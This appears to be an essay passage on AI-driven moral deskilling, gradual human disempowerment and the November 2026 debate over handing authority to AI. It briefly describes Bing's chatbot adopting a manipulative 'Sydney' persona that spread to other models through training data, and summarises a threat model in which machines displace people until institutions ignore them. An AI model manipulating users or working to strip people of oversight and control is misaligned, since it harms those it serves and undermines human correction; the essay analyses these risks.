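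The experiments used ordinary chatbots and measured what people intended just after a single exchange. Nobody checked whether they later apologised. A far more capable machine could be much better at flattering people or at helping them see the other side, depending on what its makers reward.

### Conscience in Catholic teaching

If a patient's daughter complains about his bed rails, the nurse can answer that an AI system recommended them. Catholic teaching does not accept this excuse. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican doctrinal note on AI, says that only human beings are moral agents, who decide freely, accept the consequences and can follow their conscience. People who use AI for a task and act on its results are therefore "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". The note also warns against depending too much on AI for decisions, and says that children who get used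 to chatbots may come to see their teachers as mere dispensers of information.

One can accept that people are responsible for what they delegate without sharing the theology. But it seems unfair to blame the nurse for missing a mistake she could no longer recognise. If she is at fault, it is for letting her judgement decline in the earlier years, and much of that blame belongs to the hospital that gave her no time to use it. People who delegate decisions therefore have a duty to stay competent, and their employers have a duty to make this possible.

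The Vatican's claim that only humans can have a conscience is more open to dispute, at least for future machines, since its note says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. But even if a machine had a conscience, the nurse would still need to use her own, just as she does when she works with a conscientious colleague.

Pope Leo XIV chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, who wrote the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) on the treatment of industrial workers, and he has compared AI to the industrial upheaval of that era. In November 2025 he advised American teenagers to use AI in a way that would leave them still able to think if it disappeared the next day. The Polish researchers applied much the same test to doctors when they measured how well the doctors worked without AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is devoted to "safeguarding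 the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". The pope signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

### Would the loss matter?

People have had similar fears about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objected to writing because it would make people forgetful and let them seem wise without being wise. The king was partly right, since few people today can recite an epic, but readers gained far more than they lost. Many teachers worried about pocket calculators, but when Aimee Ellington reviewed 54 studies in 2003, she found that calculators had not hindered pupils' mathematical skills.

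These precedents are reassuring about tools that do one part of a job. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, and can catch a large error with a rough estimate. But the nurse's system makes the whole decision, and she can check it only with the judgement she is losing.

Another reply is that machines free people from drudgery. Washing machines saved families hours of work each week, and hardly anyone thinks they made families less virtuous. If AI did the nurse's paperwork, she could spend more time with the old man. The hospital also exists to care for him, not to improve her character. It would be wrong to keep patients ill so that nurses could practise compassion, and if machines looked after him better, he should have them. Her loss of virtue matters, but it has to be weighed against his interests.

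Some philosophers want machines to help directly with moral judgement. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", a program that would learn its user's moral principles and apply them with more information and less bias than the user could. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers preferred a program that questions its users, as Socrates did, and leaves the conclusion to them. The nurse could easily come to defer to the first program, even though the principles were her own. The second would make her practise moral judgement, but a busy ward would probably buy the first because the second takes longer to use.

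Suppose instead that machines did all necessary work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people and that they should welcome its end. He thinks they could find achievement in games and other freely chosen pursuits. But in an article from the same year, he warns that robots might turn people from moral agents into moral patients, who receive benefits and no longer do much for themselves or one another.

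In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines machines that do everything better than people, including raising children. Human effort then has no practical use, but Bostrom still finds purposes for it. People can set themselves artificial goals, keep up traditions, and do things that others want them in particular to do.

The last of these matters most for moral life. A machine can write a perfect apology, but an injured friend wants one from the person who hurt them. Nobody else can keep a person's promise to visit. Games are a poorer substitute, because a card player can practise patience and honesty but nobody goes hungry if she fails. So moral life could survive the end of necessary work, as long as people still wanted things from one another. They might want less if a machine was always kinder and more patient than their friends.

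### Institutions that no longer need people

People who lived well in this way would still depend on whoever ran the economy and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these institutions serve people because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also, less obviously, because the institutions cannot function without them. If machines took over people's part in an institution, its leaders would have less reason to care what people want, and votes and strikes would lose much of their force, even if no machine seized power.

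Companies serve ordinary customers because those customers have money, which most of them earn as wages. The paper's example is a cup of coffee, which reaches the drinker through the work of farmers, drivers and baristas who are mostly looking after their own interests. If wages dwindled, companies might find it more profitable to serve machines instead.

Culture depends on people because ideas need someone to believe and repeat them. An idea that ruins the community holding it tends to die out with that community, which limits its harm. Machines that write, spread and learn from material could keep such an idea going without healthy human believers. A small example comes from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could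 slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped push states to build schools and extend political rights, and that even autocrats need their subjects to cooperate. A state that funded itself by taxing AI companies and had automated police would need its citizens much less. The three changes also reinforce one another, since rich companies can pay for lobbying and persuasion, and the laws they obtain make them richer.

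Deskilling would make this harder to reverse. The paper describes how companies and individuals stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect machines to take over, which makes the takeover more likely. A student who expects AI to do the work of judges has little reason to spend ten years learning to judge.

Social life would change even if everyone stayed rich, because it consists largely of people depending on one another. A woman forgives a difficult colleague partly because she has to work with him tomorrow. A new father puts up with his mother's opinions because she knows how to calm a baby. If machines did the work and calmed the baby, these people might still love each other, but they could walk away from any quarrel without losing help they needed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companions can readily supply limitless affection and patience, which most people can't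 easily get now.

The mild version of this future might look like a golden age. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In the severe version, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, and would understand the economy about as well as cattle understand a factory farm.

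The argument probably overstates how much people's protection depends on the state needing them. Norway's government gets a great deal of money from oil, but it still answers to its voters, who had a working democracy before the oil came. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Law and habit can therefore protect people whom the state does not need. But this protection relies on human officials and soldiers who obey the law and carry out what voters decide. No country has yet tested whether elections would still matter if machines did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them.

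In *Gradual Disempowerment*, ordinary progress could start the process without a sudden singularity, though the paper assumes that machines eventually become better than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress. A long stall or a serious accident would give people time to respond while institutions still depended on them.

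### Handing over a task or handing over authority

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about who should make decisions once superintelligence exists. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, they believe people should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Rivals had already spoken against the idea. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Sam Altman as saying that a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch".

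Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied holding the view. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This could explain his remark in February, which The Straits Times cited, that people will want AI to take over where lives and safety are at stake, since a passenger who lets a machine do the braking can still choose where to go.

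The distinction between delegating a task and giving up authority is sound, but people can cross the line without noticing. Suppose a town council asks an AI system to draft its budget. In the first year, the councillors check the draft line by line and make many changes. Twenty years later, the draft runs to 40,000 pages, nobody in the town hall knows how to write one, and rejecting it would leave the town's teachers unpaid the next month. The council still votes on the budget every year, so legally it has only delegated a task, but in practice it has given up its authority, though no councillor ever proposed this.

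A council keeps its authority only if it can recognise a bad budget and manage without the machine long enough to get a better one. Anthropic faces the same problem. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors entirely on its own, and says that "we may want limits", but he has not said where they should be. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he also warned against relying too heavily on AI-generated safety research, because the systems that produce it may not be trustworthy. Engineers who rarely write code themselves may find it harder to judge whether those systems can be trusted.

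Airlines have dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Autopilots do most of the flying, but pilots regularly practise in simulators for automation failures. The council could similarly draft every fifth budget itself. That budget would cost more to prepare and would probably be worse, but the councillors would still know how to reject a budget drafted for them.
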